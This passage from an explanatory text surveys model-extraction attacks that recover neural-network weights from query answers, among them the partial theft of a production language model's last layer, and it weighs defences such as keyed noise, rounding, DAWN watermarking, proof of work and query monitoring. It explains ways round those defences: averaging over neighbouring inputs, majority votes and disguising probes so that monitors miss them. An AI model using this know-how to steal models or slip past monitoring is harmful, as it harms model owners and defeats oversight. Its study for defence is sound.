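They also attacked the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can combine evidence from many neurons. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries. The layers contain 2,550 weights, excluding offsets, so the attack used more than 800,000 queries per weight.

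*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaces the walk along the boundary with a calculation on data the attacker already has. A neuron's weights help determine the direction of the decision boundary only on the side where the neuron is active. Over many dual points, the angle between the weights and the boundary's direction therefore varies more on that side. With 50 dual points per neuron, this method found 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier, compared with 337 for walking along the boundary from the same points. A further check corrected the new method's four errors.

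They combined this with cross-layer extraction and filters for false matches to attack trained networks from start to finish with labels alone, which they believe nobody had done before for deep networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and every copy agreed with its original on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. But those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't measure how often the copies agree with the originals on the images of digits and clothing that the models were trained for.

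| Attack | Target | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 4 neurons, two classes | Functionally equivalent copy | Hours on one core |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 832 neurons, 935,370 parameters | All weights, with help from the model's internals | 24.5 hours on 256 cores, without sorting |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 2,550 weights | 12.65 hours, 2.1 billion queries |
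| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 64 or 96 neurons | Whole network, over 98% agreement on noise | 400,000 dual points for six layers |

### How far this is from a deployed model

The largest network in the table has fewer than a million parameters, while large language models have billions. That network was right on only 52% of its test images, while good image models score above 99% on the same collection.

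Size is one obstacle to these attacks. They also assume that the client can send any real numbers as input and that the server computes with high precision. A service that accepts ordinary image files receives whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each colour, so an attacker can't bisect down to a millionth of a grey level. Language models take words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. Most language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp bends for the attacker to find.

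The number of queries would also be easy to notice. The attack on LeNet-5 averaged 46,000 queries a second, which is possible when the researchers run the model themselves. At 100 queries a second, the same attack would take about eight months.

All four hard-label attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning each layer's type and number of neurons. Carlini and colleagues consider this assumption modest because a few standard architectures account for most deployed models. They also mention attacks that infer such details from a processor's memory cache, but those need access to the machine. Cross-layer extraction can count neurons that never switch, but only in a layer whose size the attacker already knows.

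More detailed outputs can reveal part of a much larger model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log-probabilities to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars. This also revealed each model's width, which OpenAI had not published, but the rest of the weights remained secret.

### When an imitation is enough

A thief who only wants to open a rival lending business can train an imitation of the lender's model on its decisions. He doesn't need to know the model's architecture or send it strange inputs, and a few wrong or noisy decisions usually have little effect on the training. Training a model on another model's hidden reasoning produces the same kind of imitation.

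An exact attack needs precise answers because it uses each layer it recovers to work out the next. A defence can therefore defeat an exact attack and have almost no effect on an imitation, so the lender has to test the defence against both.

### Noise that repetition can't remove

The lender could add a little random noise to each score. If it draws new noise for every query, the attacker can send the same application many times and average the answers. Averaging 10,000 answers shrinks the noise by a factor of 100.

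To prevent this, the lender can compute the noise with a PRF:

answer = F(x) + noise(PRF(key, x)).

The same application now always gets the same noise, so repeating it reveals nothing new. The function has to be keyed because an attacker could compute the noise from a public hash and subtract it. As long as the PRF is secure, he can do no better than against a server that drew random noise once for every possible application and stored it in a table. The PRF's security proof doesn't cover how much he can learn from such a table, which requires a separate statistical analysis.

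Noise makes the exact attack much harder. Suppose the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.01. A second difference combines three answers, one of them counted twice, so its error has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.01, or about 0.024. In the two-neuron example, the attacker was measuring 0.6 and can still detect it. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the bends lie close together, so he has to take much smaller steps. With steps of 0.001, he would be looking for a value of 0.006, which is too small to detect through an error of 0.024.

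He can get around this by averaging over neighbouring inputs. The network is linear between bends, so he can submit 10,000 slightly different applications from one linear region and fit a plane to the answers. Each answer has its own noise, and the errors cancel about as well as they did when he repeated a single query.

The same applies to labels. Suppose the lender uses the PRF to choose one application in ten and reverses its decision. At each step of a bisection, Ben can send 15 applications whose incomes differ by a dollar and take the majority decision. If the true decision is the same for all of them, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 tries. The lender could reverse decisions only near the boundary to harm fewer customers, but then Ben could infer from a mixture of answers that the boundary is close.

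Rounding helps more. If the lender rounds every figure to the nearest thousand dollars before applying both the model and the PRF, all of Ben's neighbouring applications become the same application. He can no longer average over them, and he can't locate the boundary more finely than a thousand dollars. Rounding limits his precision in this way even without a key. Fixed noise also harms the honest applicant, because if the PRF turns her down by mistake, applying again won't help.

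### DAWN

A model's owner can also use a keyed choice to prove where a copy came from, instead of preventing the copying. Szyller, Atli and colleagues proposed this in *DAWN* (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks, 2019). The server gives wrong answers to a small share of queries, and a model trained on the answers learns those mistakes too.

1. The server computes an HMAC of the input with a secret key.
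2. If the first part of the result, read as a number, falls below a threshold, the server alters the answer. The threshold sets the share of altered answers, for example 0.5%.
3. The rest of the HMAC determines which wrong label to return.
4. The owner keeps a list of the altered queries and their wrong labels for each client.
5. If a suspicious model appears, a judge runs the listed inputs through it and counts how often it returns the same wrong labels.

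A client might send 100,000 pictures to a ten-class model and get 500 altered answers. An honestly trained model might match at most one in ten of those wrong labels, or about 50. If a suspected copy matches 250, the probability of a coincidence is below 2⁻³⁰⁰. Szyller and colleagues report that altering fewer than 0.5% of answers was enough to identify every copy they made with two known extraction attacks. The probability of a wrong accusation was below 2⁻⁶⁴, and accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.5 percentage points.

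Whether DAWN alters an answer depends only on the key and the input, so a client who repeats a query gets the same wrong answer again. To stop the client from detecting altered answers by changing one pixel and comparing results, DAWN reduces each input to a coarser description before computing the HMAC, so that it usually makes the same choice for similar inputs. An attacker who can change a picture enough to change its description can still identify altered answers by majority vote.

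DAWN also depends on the thief training his copy on the answers. A thief who instead solves for the weights treats a wrong label as a failed measurement and discards that search. If 0.5% of answers were altered at random, he would discard about 22% of his 50-step bisections, and the recovered weights would contain no trace of the list. DAWN also can't help against a copy used only in private, because the judge needs to query it.

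An owner might also cheat by compiling a list that incriminates an innocent competitor. DAWN makes owners register a commitment to the list, so they can't write it after seeing the competitor's model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how an owner can get around such rules by registering altered inputs that many independently trained models get wrong in the same way. A judge can check that the HMAC key selects the listed inputs, but an owner who is free to try many inputs and keys can still look for ones that support a false claim.

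For a lender, half a percent means that one applicant in 200 gets a deliberately wrong decision. That is hardly acceptable for loans, though it might be for sorting photographs.

### Making each query cost something

*Proof of work* makes clients do a computation to get each answer, without changing the answers themselves. The server sends a random challenge, and the client has to find a number that, when hashed with the challenge, gives a result beginning with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, while the server can check the result with a single hash. To avoid storing every challenge it sends, the server can attach a MAC and an expiry time to each one, but it must then keep a list of those already used.

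If each query required a fixed one second of computing, the 2.1 billion queries of the LeNet-5 attack would take 66 years on one core, or 24 days on a thousand rented cores. An imitator who needs only 50,000 answers would spend 14 hours on one core, which is too little to deter them.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) use tools from differential privacy to estimate how much information each query reveals about the model, and require more computational work from clients whose queries reveal more. In their experiments, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computing, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as much.

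This defence depends on attackers sending more revealing queries than ordinary customers do. An attacker with a large supply of realistic inputs looks like any other customer, so he has to do only the smaller amount of computation. If the server keeps a running total for each account, he can also spread his queries over many accounts. A company with a data centre can easily do the extra computation, but a customer with an old phone notices every extra second.

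### Queries that look innocent

Many proposed defences watch a client's queries for patterns that suggest extraction, such as a series of inputs that closes in on the decision boundary, and block the account if they find one. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, show that for some models an attacker can use cryptography to hide such patterns. Another of their motivating examples is a laboratory that outsources drug-design experiments and doesn't want the contractor to learn what it is looking for.

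The simplest case is a *parity function*. The input is a string of bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third of four. An attacker who wants to know whether the first position matters could simply send 1000, but a monitor might recognise this as a probe. He hides it instead:

1. He sends two random strings, 0110 and 1101. The answer is 1 both times.
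2. He XORs both strings with his real question, 0110 ⊕ 1101 ⊕ 1000 = 0011, and sends the result. The answer is again 1.
3. He XORs the three answers and gets 1, which is the answer for 1000. The first position matters.

Each string he sends looks random on its own, but a monitor could XOR combinations of his queries and discover the 1000. To prevent this, he also flips a few random bits before sending the disguised question. To find the hidden question, the monitor must then solve linear equations in which some of the bits are wrong. This problem is called *learning parity with noise* (LPN), and cryptographers believe it is hard. Sometimes a flipped bit falls on a secret position and reverses the answer, so he repeats the procedure with different random strings and takes the majority answer.

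Canetti and Karchmer prove that, under the LPN assumption, such methods exist for parity functions and decision trees. An efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing about the function or about what the learner concluded. A second version also works when the observer can change the answers. The learner then needs additional random examples from a trusted source, and stops if the answers have been tampered with.

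*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2022) derives a limit on defences from this. An *observational defence* examines a client's queries and decides whether to keep answering. It is *complete* if it lets honest clients use the model freely, and *sound* if it stops anyone from extracting the model.

A defence with both properties would be valuable because some models are thought to be hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. If the defence forced every client to send queries that look like honest random ones, an attacker would have only random examples to learn from, and the difficulty of doing so would protect the model.

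Karchmer proves that no efficient observational defence for polynomial-size decision trees can be both sound and complete, even in a basic sense of completeness, if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard for attackers with subexponential time (more than polynomial but less than exponential). The attacker disguises his chosen queries as honest random ones, and a monitor that could tell the two apart would solve LPN.

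The theorem covers decision trees but not neural networks, and it assumes that honest clients send bits drawn uniformly at random. Real loan applications and photographs are distributed very differently. Karchmer extends the attack to inputs whose bits are independent but biased towards 0 or 1, though only for functions that depend on a small number of the bits, about the logarithm of the total. In real loan applications, income and debt are related, so a monitor might notice an applicant with an implausible combination of the two.

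The limit also applies only to defences that monitor queries. A lender can still add noise, round its inputs, require proof of work, or allow each verified customer only ten applications a year. That cap would have stopped the broker, who needed 24 applications to copy the linear model, unless two other customers applied on his behalf.
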